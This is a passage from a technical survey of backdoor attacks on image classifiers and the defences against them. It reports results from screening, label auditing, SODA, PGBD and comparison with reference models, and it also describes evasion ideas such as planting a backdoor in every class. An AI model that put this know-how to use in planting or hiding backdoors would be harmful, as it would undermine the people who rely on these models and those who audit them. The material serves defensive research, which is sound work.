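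Suppose an attacker supplies photographs of cats in hats. Photographers who dress up their cats with no intention to deceive could have produced exactly the same training set. A screening method that uses only the training set must return the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a network classify it as "tennis ball" because of how ordinary photographs show that class. For such inherent backdoors, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that Activation Clustering's silhouette scores did not distinguish triggered images from clean ones.

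The argument shows that every screening method needs an assumption about the data or the attack, and that an attacker can try to violate that assumption. It does not prove that screening is useless. Spectral Signatures derives from an older branch of statistics that often assumes clean data follow something like a normal distribution, but nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.

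### Searching for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to the attack's success: the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature φ as a yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a hat". Its output function g(k) is the network's average margin on images with that feature when exactly k other images with it are in the training set. The margin is the score for the label given in the data minus the highest score for any other label. The strength of the feature is then

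s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature's strength is the effect of adding one more example that contains it. The assumption is that, among all features that occur in the same number of images, the trigger is strongest when a fixed share of these images, usually half, is in the training set.

To find it without knowing what to look for, they estimate how much each training image affects every other:

1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data.
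2. For each image j, fit weights Wᵢⱼ that predict its margin from which images i were in the training set.
3. Search for a group G of a given size that maximises the sum over all j in G of (average Wᵢⱼ for i in G − average Wᵢⱼ for i outside G).
4. Repeat the search with different starting points and group sizes, and score each image by how often it appears in the solutions.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, usually 10% of the data, and retrain.

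Poisoned images should appear together because each teaches the network to classify the others as the attacker wants. The experiments used CIFAR-10 with small pixel patterns as triggers, and some of the attacks kept the correct labels. The table shows accuracy on triggered images in three of the eight settings.

| Attack | No defense | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | Strongest feature |
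|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% of images | 20% | 20% | 31% | 85% |
| Wrong labels, 5% of images | 13% | 13% | 14% | 83% |
| Correct labels, 5% of images | 42% | 51% | 86% | 85% |

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures barely weakened the two backdoors that used wrong labels, even though the triggers were artificial. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned images with a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 do not separate well from clean ones in feature space. The two defences' poor results on worn objects are therefore weak evidence that natural triggers are unusually hard to screen for.

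Removing so much data lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Training the 100,000 networks for one experiment took about a day on 16 GPUs. A competing method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better on triggered images in six of the eight settings and worse in the other two. This method assumes that learning from poisoned images does not help the network classify clean ones. Relabelled green cars may well satisfy that assumption, because the rule "green cars are frogs" does not help classify other pictures.

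Nobody has reported running either method on a natural feature. The green car fits the strongest-feature assumption in one respect, which is that each poisoned example can have a large effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 poisoned examples raise the margin for "frog" on green cars from −8 to +4. Each example then adds 0.4 on average, compared with 0.016 if the same rise were spread over 750 patched images.

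But the assumption is about how green cars compare with other features that occur in about 30 images, and natural features that rare can be strong too. Khaddaj and colleagues note that adding one photograph of a rare dog breed can quickly improve accuracy on that breed. Thirty photographs of an unusual frog might support one another as strongly as 30 green cars do. The defender would then remove both groups and lose accuracy on those frogs.

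Common attributes create the opposite problem. With 5% of the data poisoned, half of the patched images were enough to teach the network the whole rule, so adding one more had almost no effect and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Images with the trigger barely stood out until Khaddaj and colleagues trained each network on 30% of the data instead. A common attribute, such as good lighting in photographs of hand signs, could cause the same failure.

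### Checking whether the label fits

The images with hats are difficult to screen for because their labels are correct. A green car labelled "frog" is easier to catch, since anyone who looks at the photograph can see that the label is wrong, even without knowing that colour is the trigger. An attack that relabels images leaves such an error in every poisoned example.

A common way to find label errors is to divide the data into parts and, for each part, train a network on the others and compare its predictions with that part's labels. This works when errors are scattered at random, because errors in the training parts don't lead the network to make the same errors on the remaining part. A relabelling attack, however, gives similar images the same wrong label. If the defender splits the data into five equal parts, each network trains on about 24 of the 30 green cars, all labelled "frog". It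 will probably predict "frog" for the other six as well, so the wrong labels pass the check.

Exclusionary reclassification avoids this by removing the whole suspicious cluster before training the new network. But it can expose the green cars only if clustering has already grouped nearly all of them together.

A model trained on other data does not have this problem. One example is CLIP, which matches images to captions. In *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP classified 86.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without training on that dataset. CLIP never learned the attacker's labels, so nothing in particular would lead it to classify a green car as a frog.

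Flagging every image where CLIP disagrees with the label would produce mostly false alarms. If CLIP misclassifies 13.3% of the 50,000 training images, it will flag about 6,650 correct labels along with the 30 planted ones. A defender could rank the images by how much higher CLIP scores another class than the labeled one, because a car and a frog are much easier to tell apart than a cat and a dog. Removing all the flagged images would also remove the poison, but it would discard many useful hard examples.

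Xu and colleagues tested CGD, a defense that uses CLIP to separate poisoned from clean training data. Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, average attack success was 0.2% with CGD. The averages for eight other defenses applied during training ranged from 20% to 46%. Two of the attacks, FLIP and GCB, are clean-image attacks, which change labels but leave the training images alone. With CGD, FLIP succeeded 0.5% of the time and GCB 0%. This is encouraging for relabelled natural photographs, but the comparison does not include a trigger that is an attribute, such as a car's colour.

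A developer who finds wrong labels can correct them instead of discarding the images. Chen and colleagues did this for a digit-recognition network whose training data was 33% poisoned, and continued training it on the corrected images. Training converged after 14 passes, compared with 80 from scratch, and the network's error rate fell from about a third to below 2% for every class.

### Auditing predictions after training

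A customer who buys a finished network usually cannot inspect its training labels, but can check its answers. Xu and colleagues built PRISM for this situation. It compares each prediction with the judgement of a vision-language model, a model trained on images and text together, such as CLIP:

1. The suspect network gives an image the label y.
2. The vision-language model scores every class. Half of each score measures how similar the image is to a caption for the class, and the other half how similar it is to a prototype, the average of earlier images that PRISM accepted for that class.
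3. PRISM computes how well y fits the image: Δ = exp(S_y − max S_i over all i ≠ y), where S_i is the score for class i.
4. It accepts y if Δ is above a threshold for that class. Otherwise, it replaces y with the vision-language model's own answer.

The threshold is

τ_y = μ_y + [ζ + (γ_y/6)(ζ² − 1)]σ_y

Here μ_y, σ_y and γ_y are the mean, standard deviation and skewness of Δ for class y, and PRISM updates them as new images arrive. Xu and colleagues set ζ to −2, so the threshold lies about two standard deviations below the mean, with a correction for skewness.

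Suppose, using invented numbers, that Δ for frogs has a mean of 1.06 and a standard deviation of 0.04, with no skew, so the threshold is 0.98. The suspect network labels a green car "frog", while CLIP scores the image 0.20 for "frog" and 0.29 for "car". Then Δ = exp(−0.09) = 0.91, which is below the threshold, so PRISM returns "car". This is a major advantage over purification because PRISM doesn't have to remove the green paint or even detect that the paint caused the error.

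The tests covered 11 attacks: one that adds a patch, one that blends in a picture, four that adapt the change to each image, three that keep the correct training labels, and the two clean-image attacks. Of these, the clean-image attacks are the most similar to relabelling green cars. On CIFAR-10, PRISM reduced average attack success from 96.4% to 0.8% and raised clean accuracy from 92.0% to 93.2%.

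| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Attack success before | Attack success with ZIP | Attack success with PRISM | False alarm rate of PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 99% | 88% | 1% | 12% |
| GCB | 100% | 100% | 4% | 20% |

The false alarm rate is the share of clean images that the suspect network classified correctly but PRISM challenged. It reached 39% for GCB on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A false alarm does not always cause an error, because CLIP may also give the right answer. Clean accuracy rose for both attacks on CIFAR-10.

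PRISM can also catch attacks that a label check before training would miss. An attacker who adds cats in hats with the label "cat" leaves no wrong label in the training data. If the trained network then classifies a dog in a hat as "cat", an outside model can notice the error. For the three attacks that kept correct labels, attack success under PRISM was at most 2.2% on CIFAR-10.

Methods that look for outliers in the training data are less dependable here. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), 100 of 800 images were poisoned but correctly labelled, and Spectral Signatures flagged 135 of the 800. It found none of the poisoned images in most of the class pairs tested, and nearly half in one. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 17 poisoned ones.

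Checking labels before training can prevent the network from learning the backdoor. PRISM leaves the backdoor in place, so the developer or customer has to run an outside model on every input for as long as the network is in use. With CLIP as the outside model, PRISM took 12.5 milliseconds per image.

### What an outside model cannot check

An outside model can flag a label as wrong only if it can distinguish the classes. CLIP classified only 25% of German traffic signs correctly, but PRISM reduced the average success rate of the 11 attacks on them from 79.0% to 3.6%. Part of this reduction came from learning from incoming images. In a separate comparison on the same signs, attack success was 3.4% with these updates and 23.7% without them. Clean accuracy on the signs fell from 98.0% to 93.4% because PRISM sometimes replaced a correct answer with CLIP's wrong one.

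The loss was larger on medical images of tissue. CLIP's accuracy on these images was 53.7%, and using it to audit a network lowered the network's accuracy from 98.7% to 87.9%. Xu and colleagues then used CLIP to filter the inputs of a specialised medical model, which audited the suspect network. Accuracy recovered to 95.8%, and the attack succeeded 4.5% of the time, even though they had deliberately put the same backdoor in the specialised model. Without CLIP's filtering, the two backdoored models gave the same wrong answer, and the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time.

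Several of Sun and colleagues' backdoors could be hard to detect for similar reasons. A T-shirt and a pullover look alike, and the hand signs for A and E are both closed fists that a general model may confuse. The difference between Δ for a correct label and Δ for the attacker's label might then be too small to notice. Face recognition is harder still because CLIP has no useful caption for a private individual. A defender could compare faces with a separate recognition model, but sunglasses or a bandana would cover part of the face.

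Attackers can also mislead CLIP. When Xu and colleagues wrote the word "Plane" on CIFAR-10 pictures, CLIP alone classified 60% of them as planes, and attack success against PRISM rose from 1.3% to 15.6%. They did not test triggers that add visible features of the target class, arguing that such an image no longer clearly belongs to its original class.

Ordinary label noise makes an alarm hard to interpret. If 1% of CIFAR-10's training labels were wrong by accident, the dataset would contain 500 errors, far more than the 30 planted ones. If those errors were spread evenly over the 90 possible pairs of true class and wrong label, each pair would have five or six, so 30 extra cars labelled "frog" would stand out. But real mistakes cluster in similar classes, so an attacker who relabels cats as dogs could hide the changes among them. A developer who only wants clean data can correct every error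 without deciding who caused it, but one who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the data needs more evidence than a wrong label.

Ordinary use can also reveal natural triggers. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers with 26 common accessories, and more than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. Headbands and hats were among those that set it off most often. An audit of everyday predictions could therefore collect examples of the backdoor before anyone used it deliberately. However, an attacker could add correctly labelled photographs of other bandanas to the training data, which greatly reduced these accidental activations when Wenger and colleagues tried it.

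## Measuring neuron influence and repairing the model

Auditing each prediction with an outside model leaves the backdoor in the network. A defender who has the weights can try to remove it, usually by training the network further on clean images or by deleting suspicious neurons. Semantic triggers make this difficult because a small clean sample often contains no green cars, so further training on it does little to stop the network from labelling them as frogs.

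Sun and colleagues designed their method, SODA, for this situation. It first identifies which two classes the backdoor connects, then creates substitutes for the missing triggered images. It does not assume that the trigger is small. The running example is a digit network that classifies an 8 on a blue background as a 3.

### Changing one neuron at a time

SODA examines the last layer of neurons before the class scores. It replaces the value x of one neuron with

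x′ = ax + b

and records how much the average score of each class changes:

influence of x on class c = | E[y_c] − E[y_c | do(x = x′)] |

Here y_c is the score for class c, E is an average over clean images, and do(x = x′) means that the defender sets this neuron's value to x′ and leaves the other neurons in its layer unchanged. Sun and colleagues set a and b to 1, so SODA raises each neuron's value by 1.

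The constant b matters because a neuron that responds to the trigger may be inactive on every clean image. Suppose each class score is a weighted sum of the neuron values, as in most final layers. Switching a neuron off changes the score by its weight times its value, which is 0 if the neuron is inactive. Raising the neuron's value by 1 changes the score by the weight, whatever the image. For such a layer, SODA's measure of influence is the size of the weight, so it can reveal a neuron's connection to a class even if the neuron is inactive on every clean image.

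Two experiments support this choice. Sun and colleagues identified the neurons that stood out on triggered images but not on clean ones, then checked how many SODA could find from clean images alone. It found 90% of them on average, along with 27% of the neurons that stood out only on clean images. A standard influence estimate found 63% of the first group and 76% of the second. When they replaced SODA's measurement with one that leaves out each neuron in turn, the detector correctly identified only three of the 14 backdoors and raised a false alarm on one clean network.

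### Finding the target and victim classes

Each class now has a profile, which lists every neuron's influence on that class's score. SODA computes the Pearson correlation between each profile and the average profile of the other classes. A class that depends on unusual neurons should have a low correlation.

For example, suppose a layer has four neurons, and their average influence on the other classes is (3, 2, 1, 1). An ordinary class with the profile (4, 2, 1, 1) has a correlation of 0.98 with that average. If a backdoor gives the fourth neuron a strong influence on the target class, that class's profile might be (3, 2, 1, 4), and its correlation with the average falls to 0.13.

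The table shows the values for the digit network. The last column gives the average score for the answer "3" on clean images of each digit. SODA uses these averages to find the victim class.

| Digit | Correlation with the other profiles | Score for "3" on clean images of this digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | −1.37 |
| 1 | 0.64 | −2.12 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.45 | – |
| 4 | 0.71 | −2.55 |
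| 5 | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 0.67 | −2.27 |
| 7 | 0.74 | −0.29 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 0.66 | −1.11 |

SODA applies the same kind of outlier test as Neural Cleanse, but to correlations instead of mask sizes. The median correlation is 0.68. Class 3 has an anomaly index of 4.4 and the next highest is 1.5, so SODA flags class 3 as the target.

To find the victim class, SODA looks for a class whose clean images score unusually high for the target class. Ordinary 8s should score high for "3" because the network learned its backdoor from 8s labeled "3". Class 8 does score highest, but the result is less clear than for the target class. Its anomaly index, calculated as in Neural Cleanse, is only 1.6, compared with 1.3 for class 5.

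Similar classes can also produce high scores, so if SODA finds several possible victims, it discards those where the effect works in both directions, as with two similar categories of face photographs. K-Arm's symmetry check is based on the same reasoning.

### Rebuilding triggered images without a size limit

SODA takes a clean image of the victim class and changes it until the network assigns it to the target class. Starting from a picture of an 8, it solves

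maximise over i: f_t(i) − λ‖i‖²

where i is the image, f_t(i) is its score for target class t, and the second term keeps pixel values from growing too large. The search ends when the network is confident enough in the answer "3", or after 2,000 steps. SODA repeats this to produce about 100 images.

Neural Cleanse has to find a small pattern because small size is its only evidence that a class is a target. SODA has already identified the target and victim classes from the neurons and class scores, so its change to the image can be any size. The change can also differ between images, and it only has to work on the victim class, such as 8s. When the trigger is a green car, the search can alter each car separately and does not have to turn trucks and cats into frogs.

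However, the search need not recreate the real trigger. Suitable pixel changes can push even a clean network towards "3", so the rebuilt images might contain strokes of a 3 or meaningless noise instead of a blue background. A repair that uses these images succeeds only if it also stops the network from responding to the planted feature.

The repair adds the rebuilt images to the clean sample and minimises

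L = L₁ − αL₂

L₁ is the penalty for wrong answers on both groups of images, with the rebuilt images labelled as the victim class. L₂ is the penalty for not labelling the rebuilt images as the target, so subtracting it trains the model not to give them that label. SODA adjusts only weights on paths through the neurons with an unusually strong influence on the target class. The other neurons mostly support correct answers, so leaving them alone should protect accuracy. In the digit network, five passes over the data reduced attack success from 98% to 0% and clean accuracy from 98.2% to 97.5%.

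### Results on attribute triggers

On the 21 networks that had defeated Neural Cleanse and K-Arm, SODA identified the correct victim and target classes for all 14 backdoors and raised no false alarms on the seven clean networks. Detection took at most three minutes per network. After repair, attack success was 0% in every backdoored network. Clean accuracy fell by two percentage points on average. The largest loss was 4.9 points, in the larger green car network.

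These are by far the best published results on attribute triggers, but they come from small samples. A detector that wrongly flagged one clean network in five would correctly clear all seven clean networks about 21% of the time. Sun and colleagues also tested four more clean digit networks, including three with far fewer training images for one digit, and SODA cleared them all. The repair test appears to have used only seven photographs of green cars. With that few, a repaired network that still called one green car in three a frog would make no such error about 6% of the time. The results also leave out how often the repaired networks gave the correct label. A green car that the network now calls a truck would count as a successful repair.

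How well SODA works depends on which layer it measures. In a test with three CIFAR-10 networks, measuring a deep layer worked as well as measuring the last one. Measuring a middle layer revealed the green car backdoor but missed the striped wall. Measuring a layer near the input revealed neither and took almost ten hours per network. Sun and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to simple features that have less influence on the final answer.

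SODA was also tested against an attacker who knows how it works. During training, this attacker adds a penalty that evens out the activation patterns in the last layer. At the two highest penalty settings, SODA missed the backdoor, but the network's accuracy fell to 21% or less. At the next highest setting, SODA detected the backdoor, and accuracy still fell to 77%.

### A backdoor in every class

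A simpler way to evade the detector is to make every class a target, so that there are no normal classes for comparison. If every class had a correlation of about 0.45, the median would also be about 0.45, and the digit network's class 3 would no longer stand out. Berta and colleagues raise this objection to SODA. *MM-BD* (2022), which proposes another detector, describes the same problem for any test that looks for outliers across classes. A defender would need a threshold that doesn't depend on comparing the model's classes.

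Berta and colleagues tested the objection by planting a different backdoor in each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 networks. On networks trained to resist small pixel changes, SODA's Youden's J fell from 0.64 with one backdoor to 0.21 with ten. In their independent test, SODA also detected backdoors in ordinary networks much less well than in the original study, even with a single backdoor. However, their attack adds unrelated pictures to a class and has no victim class, while SODA was built to find pairs of classes.

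An attacker who can add pictures to the training set can easily plant ten backdoors, and average accuracy in the ordinary networks was still 93%. An attacker who can only relabel existing photographs would have to find a suitable feature for every target class, and relabelling more photographs would probably reduce accuracy more. Nobody has reported testing SODA against this kind of attack.

### Other repairs on the same networks

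Sun and colleagues applied four other repairs to their 14 backdoored networks:

- **NAD** (Neural Attention Distillation) fine-tunes the suspect network to imitate the internal attention patterns of a cleaner "teacher" network.
- **ANP** (Adversarial Neuron Pruning) looks for neurons that are unusually sensitive to disturbance and removes them.
- **MOTH** trains the network so that moving an image from one class to another requires a larger change.
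- **DFR** retrains only the last layer. Its purpose is to stop a network from relying on misleading correlations, such as a background that often appears with one class.

The first table gives the averages, and the second shows how often each attack still succeeded after repair.

| Repair | Average attack success after repair | Networks with attack success below 25% | Average change in clean accuracy |
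|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 0% | 14 of 14 | −2 points |
| NAD | 34% | 7 of 14 | −3 points |
| ANP | 52% | 6 of 14 | −2 points |
| DFR | 68% | 4 of 14 | −2 points |
| MOTH | 92% | 1 of 14 | −11 points |

| Trigger | NAD | ANP | DFR | MOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green car, smaller network | 71% | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| Green car, larger network | 29% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| Car in front of a striped wall, smaller network | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
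| Car in front of a striped wall, larger network | 17% | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| Turn-left sign, dark background | 7% | 0% | 3% | 100% |
| Keep-left sign, dark background | 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| T-shirt with horizontal stripes | 11% | 94% | 0% | 94% |
| Plaid shirt | 31% | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| Digit 8 on blue | 17% | 0% | 12% | 100% |
| Digit 2 on black | 0% | 21% | 5% | 100% |
| Hand sign A in good light | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
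| Hand sign Z in poor light | 100% | 2% | 100% | 98% |
| Black-and-white brain | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kangaroo on grass | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The type of trigger does not explain well which repairs worked. ANP nearly removed the green car backdoor from the smaller network but not from the larger one, while NAD worked better on the larger one. NAD eliminated both Caltech-101 backdoors but lowered clean accuracy by 17 points for the brain and 10 for the kangaroo. ANP stopped the attack triggered by poor light but lowered clean accuracy by 19 points. All four repairs left the backdoor triggered by good light almost intact.

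DFR's successes may depend on what the clean sample contains. The digit images have random photographs as backgrounds, so the defender's sample probably includes many correctly labeled digits on blue. Retraining on them can teach the last layer that blue does not mean "3". A sample with no green cars would provide no such counterexample. But this doesn't explain the traffic sign results, where DFR removed only one of two backdoors that both used a dark background.

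MOTH's failure follows more directly from its design. It makes it harder to turn a car into a frog by changing pixels, but an attacker can use a photograph of a green car without changing any. Some of ANP's failures may be due to its settings. In four networks, it didn't change attack success or clean accuracy at all, so it may have removed no important neurons. More aggressive pruning might have weakened those backdoors, but it would probably have reduced accuracy more.

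A method that works on an artificial "semantic" trigger may also fail on a natural one. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) shrank a CIFAR-10 picture of a car to 8 × 8 pixels and pasted it onto other images as a trigger. The backdoor survived a pruning method called CLP but not FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the network's errors. FT-SAM was less successful when the trigger was sunglasses that people wore.

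### Penalising movement towards the target class

SODA needs to rebuild triggered images before it can repair a network. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025), avoid this step. Their method, PGBD, starts from the observation that a trigger moves an image's activations away from its true class and towards the target class. It fine-tunes the network on clean images to discourage movement in that direction:

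1. For each class c, compute a prototype P_c, a typical set of activations for clean images in the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the direction from each class to the target class t, V_c = P_t − P_c.
3. For each clean image x, measure how far its activations A(x) lie from the prototype of its own class, L_p = ‖A(x) − P_c‖².
4. Fine-tune the network with the loss L = L₀ + λL_s, where L₀ is the ordinary classification loss and

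L_s = cosine similarity between ∇L_p and V_c

The gradient ∇L_p points from the prototype towards the image's activations, so it shows how the image differs from a typical member of its class. L_s is high when this difference points towards the target. In the experiments, λ is 10, and fine-tuning takes 35 passes over the clean data. An optional step computes the directions in the richer feature space of a large pretrained model, which helps preserve clean accuracy.

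Suppose that three activations respond to car shapes, frog shapes and green. The car prototype is (6, 0, 0). If frogs are often green, the frog prototype might be (0, 6, 3), and the direction from car to frog is (−6, 6, 3). A green car with the activations (6, 0, 9) differs from the car prototype by (0, 0, 9), and the cosine similarity between this shift and the car-to-frog direction is 1/3, so the penalty discourages green to some extent. If frogs were not green, the frog prototype would be (0, 6, 0) and the similarity would be 0, so the penalty would not affect this trigger. A feature that the trigger shares with the target class helps PGBD, but it can cause Ex-Ray to dismiss a planted trigger as natural. Amula and colleagues found that the true shift caused by a trigger aligned well with the direction between prototypes in the last convolutional layer, but they did not test a trigger like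 green paint.

The preprint *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) uses objects on faces as semantic triggers. Its images come from a public collection of 5,559 pictures of 180 celebrities, with ten people chosen for each trigger. The sunglasses are real, while Snapchat filters supplied one tattoo design and several masks. The preprint reports poisoning rates of 10% for sunglasses and masks and 5% for the tattoo, with an average of 41 to 53 images per person. In the table, MCL is a repair method that relies on a reconstructed trigger.

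| Repair | Sunglasses: attack success | Sunglasses: clean accuracy | Tattoo: attack success | Tattoo: clean accuracy | Mask: attack success | Mask: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 93% | 72% | 78% | 100% | 69% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74% | 98% | 32% | 92% | 21% | 73% |
| NAD | 40% | 70% | 18% | 85% | 0% | 28% |
| FT-SAM | 26% | 89% | 9% | 92% | 48% | 76% |
| MCL | 38% | 33% | 2% | 40% | 10% | 21% |
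| PGBD | 5% | 72% | 2% | 87% | 3% | 63% |
| PGBD with no assumed target | 2% | 63% | 4% | 74% | 0% | 54% |

Only PGBD and its variant reduced attack success to 5% or less for all three triggers. For sunglasses, however, PGBD lowered clean accuracy by 22 percentage points. Amula and colleagues rank the methods by a score that averages the relative reduction in attack success and the share of clean accuracy retained. On sunglasses, PGBD scores only slightly higher than FT-SAM (0.86 versus 0.83). A defender would have to choose between PGBD's network, which lets in one attacker in 20 but misidentifies 28% of ordinary faces, and FT-SAM's, which lets in one in four but misidentifies 11%.

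The earlier repairs worked better on the tattoo than on sunglasses, which Amula and colleagues attribute to the tattoo always having the same design. MCL's low accuracy also shows the drawback of relying on a reconstructed trigger. A version of PGBD that used one left the mask attack with a 57% success rate.

The basic version of PGBD also relies on trigger inversion for the target class, which it takes from Neural Cleanse. Amula and colleagues consider its predictions reliable, but Neural Cleanse usually identified the wrong person as the target on Sarkar and colleagues' face models. The variant with no assumed target avoids this risk by treating each class as the target in turn, and it can also handle a backdoor in every class. When a patch made CIFAR-10 networks assign images of each class to the next class in the list, this variant reduced attack success from 85% to 1% with no loss of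 clean accuracy. When the trigger was sunglasses, it lowered accuracy by 30 points.

Amula and colleagues call PGBD the first defense against semantic attacks, although SODA had removed attribute backdoors a year earlier. The two studies complement each other, since SODA was tested on attributes of a single victim class and PGBD on trigger objects that work on anybody. Abbasi and colleagues caution that such repairs need more information or computing power than simpler defenses and may fail if an attacker hides the trigger within ordinary variation. They recommend combining these repairs with screening of the training data.

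### When another trigger still works

Repairing a network so that it ignores the original trigger may leave the backdoor open to other triggers. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that this can happen because many different images can lead to the same region of the network's feature space.

They first estimate the direction in which the original trigger moves the activations:

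d = (average triggered activations − average clean activations) / length of that difference

In a CIFAR-10 network with a patch trigger, shifting clean activations along d raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%, without putting a patch on any image. They then searched for pixel changes that produce a similar shift:

maximise over x: −ℓ(f(x), yₜ) + β⟨A(x), d⟩

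The first term pushes the image x towards the target class yₜ, and the second pushes its activations along d. A limit on how much each pixel may change keeps x close to the original image.

The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10 after applying either NAD or BAN's repair step, which fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons. Random guessing would pick the target class about 10% of the time.

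| Original trigger | Original trigger after BAN | New patterns after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | New patterns after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Slight warp | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Hello Kitty overlay | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| Input-aware pattern | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

Abad and colleagues also tested a defender who knows the original trigger exactly. They stamped it on training images with the correct labels and fine-tuned the network, as in the unlearning step of Neural Cleanse. This reduced the success rate to near chance for most triggers, but new patterns often remained highly effective. Perfect trigger inversion would therefore not guarantee a complete repair. Even after they unlearned the new patterns, a fresh search on CIFAR-10 still succeeded more than 95% of the time for the patch, warp and overlay backdoors. *Breaking the False Sense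 of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) had already argued that the original backdoor persists in repaired networks and that an attacker can reactivate it by modifying the trigger.

The high success rates may not come entirely from the backdoor. Tao and colleagues' work on inherent backdoors showed that computed pixel changes can also fool clean networks. Abad and colleagues found that the original triggers worked no better than chance on clean networks, but they do not report running the new search on those networks. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 63 to 87% success rate is left over from the backdoor and how much is ordinary vulnerability. Before any repair, a standard search that ignored d succeeded on 98% of images in the CIFAR-10 network with a patch, even with a tighter limit on pixel changes.

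The new patterns also differ from image to image and must be added digitally, so an attacker who relies on a real green car could not use them directly. The equivalent risk for a semantic backdoor is that a related natural feature, such as turquoise paint, might still trigger it. Hats, for example, set off Wenger and colleagues' bandana backdoor. The tests of SODA and PGBD measured only the response to the planted feature after repair. Testing the repaired networks on photographs of similar colours or accessories would be a simple way to check whether they had lost the backdoor or only their response to one version of the trigger.

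## Comparing a suspect model with trusted reference models

SODA looks for a class that stands out from the others in the same network. A defender who knows the intended training data and settings can instead train clean networks in the same way and check whether the suspect network behaves like them. Berta and colleagues built a detector that measures how far a network's outputs are from those of clean ones, so it does not need to reconstruct a trigger.

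### Mystery shopping for a backdoor

In one scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer of a company that trains models for others. The authority gives the company a data set and a training recipe, which specifies details such as the architecture and the number of training passes. The company returns a trained network, and the authority has to decide whether the company added a backdoor.

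The authority cannot simply train its own copy and compare the weights, because two honest training runs rarely end with the same weights. They may start from different random weights and see the images in a different order. Different hardware can also change the results. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reports that multiplying the same two short lists of numbers on two types of NVIDIA chip gave 0 on one and 0.002 on the other. Such differences can grow during training, so the authority needs to know how much honest networks differ.

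A dishonest company in this scenario adds a whole category of unrelated pictures to one class, such as photographs of fruit and vegetables labelled "horse". It trains the network on

D ∪ B

where D is the authority's data and B contains the added pictures, all with the target label. Any picture from the added category then acts as a trigger. Fruit belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so this backdoor has no victim class.

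The change to the training data is also much larger than in the green car attack. For CIFAR-10, Berta and colleagues added all the images from one randomly chosen group of the 20 in CIFAR-100, a related dataset. Each group has about 2,500 training images, compared with 30 green cars. For Imagenette, they added one more class from ImageNet. On average, the backdoors in standard networks worked about 90% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images was the same as in clean networks.

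### Measuring the distance between two networks

The method has four steps:

1. The authority trains 14 clean networks with different random seeds and 14 poisoned ones, each with a randomly chosen target class and added category.
2. It runs the suspect network and a clean reference network on the same test images and compares their logits, the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities.
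3. It combines the differences into one distance for each clean reference network and takes the median of these distances as the suspect's score.
4. It reports a backdoor if the score exceeds a threshold.

The distance on a single image x is

d(x) = 1 − ⟨z₁, z₂⟩ / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two networks' lists of logits for x. This is one minus their cosine similarity, so it is 0 when the scores have the same proportions.

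Suppose a clean network and a poisoned one both classify images as horse, ship or cat, with logits invented for this example. For a photograph of a horse, the clean network gives (8, 1, 1) and the poisoned one gives (7, 2, 1), a cosine distance of about 0.01. For a photograph of an apple, the clean network gives (1, 2, 1), which favours no class strongly, while the poisoned one gives (8, 1, 1), and the distance rises to about 0.45.

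Berta and colleagues reduce these values to one distance per pair of networks by taking the standard deviation over all test images. They found this more reliable overall than the average, median or maximum, plausibly because a backdoor causes large differences on a few images and small ones elsewhere, which raises the standard deviation more than the average.

The authority then picks the threshold that gives the highest Youden's J on its own 28 networks. If the clean networks score between 0.10 and 0.14 and the poisoned ones between 0.17 and 0.25, any threshold between 0.14 and 0.17 separates them perfectly, and the method uses the midpoint. In the experiments, Berta and colleagues classified each network with a threshold calibrated on the other 27.

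### Choosing the test images

The authority does not have the images the company added, so it has to find others on which a poisoned network behaves unusually. Berta and colleagues tried five sets: the training images, ordinary test images, random noise, adversarial images and inverted images. They made the adversarial images by changing the pixels of test images to raise the network's error.

Inverted images are the most direct attempt to find the backdoor. They should activate a class strongly while differing from its normal examples, as a picture of fruit does for the poisoned horse class. The method starts with an ordinary training image of class y and its activations h in the layer before the logits. It then solves

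minimise over ĥ: γ cos(h, ĥ) − p_y(ĥ)

p_y(ĥ) is the probability of class y that the network computes from the activations ĥ. The first term pushes ĥ away from the ordinary example, the second keeps it in the class, and γ, set to 0.1, balances the two. A second search trains a small generator network to produce an image with these activations. The authority makes ten such images for each class and keeps only those that the network assigns to that class with probability at least 0.5.

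When Berta and colleagues applied this to a network whose horse class contained fruit and vegetables, the images for "horse" resembled fruit.

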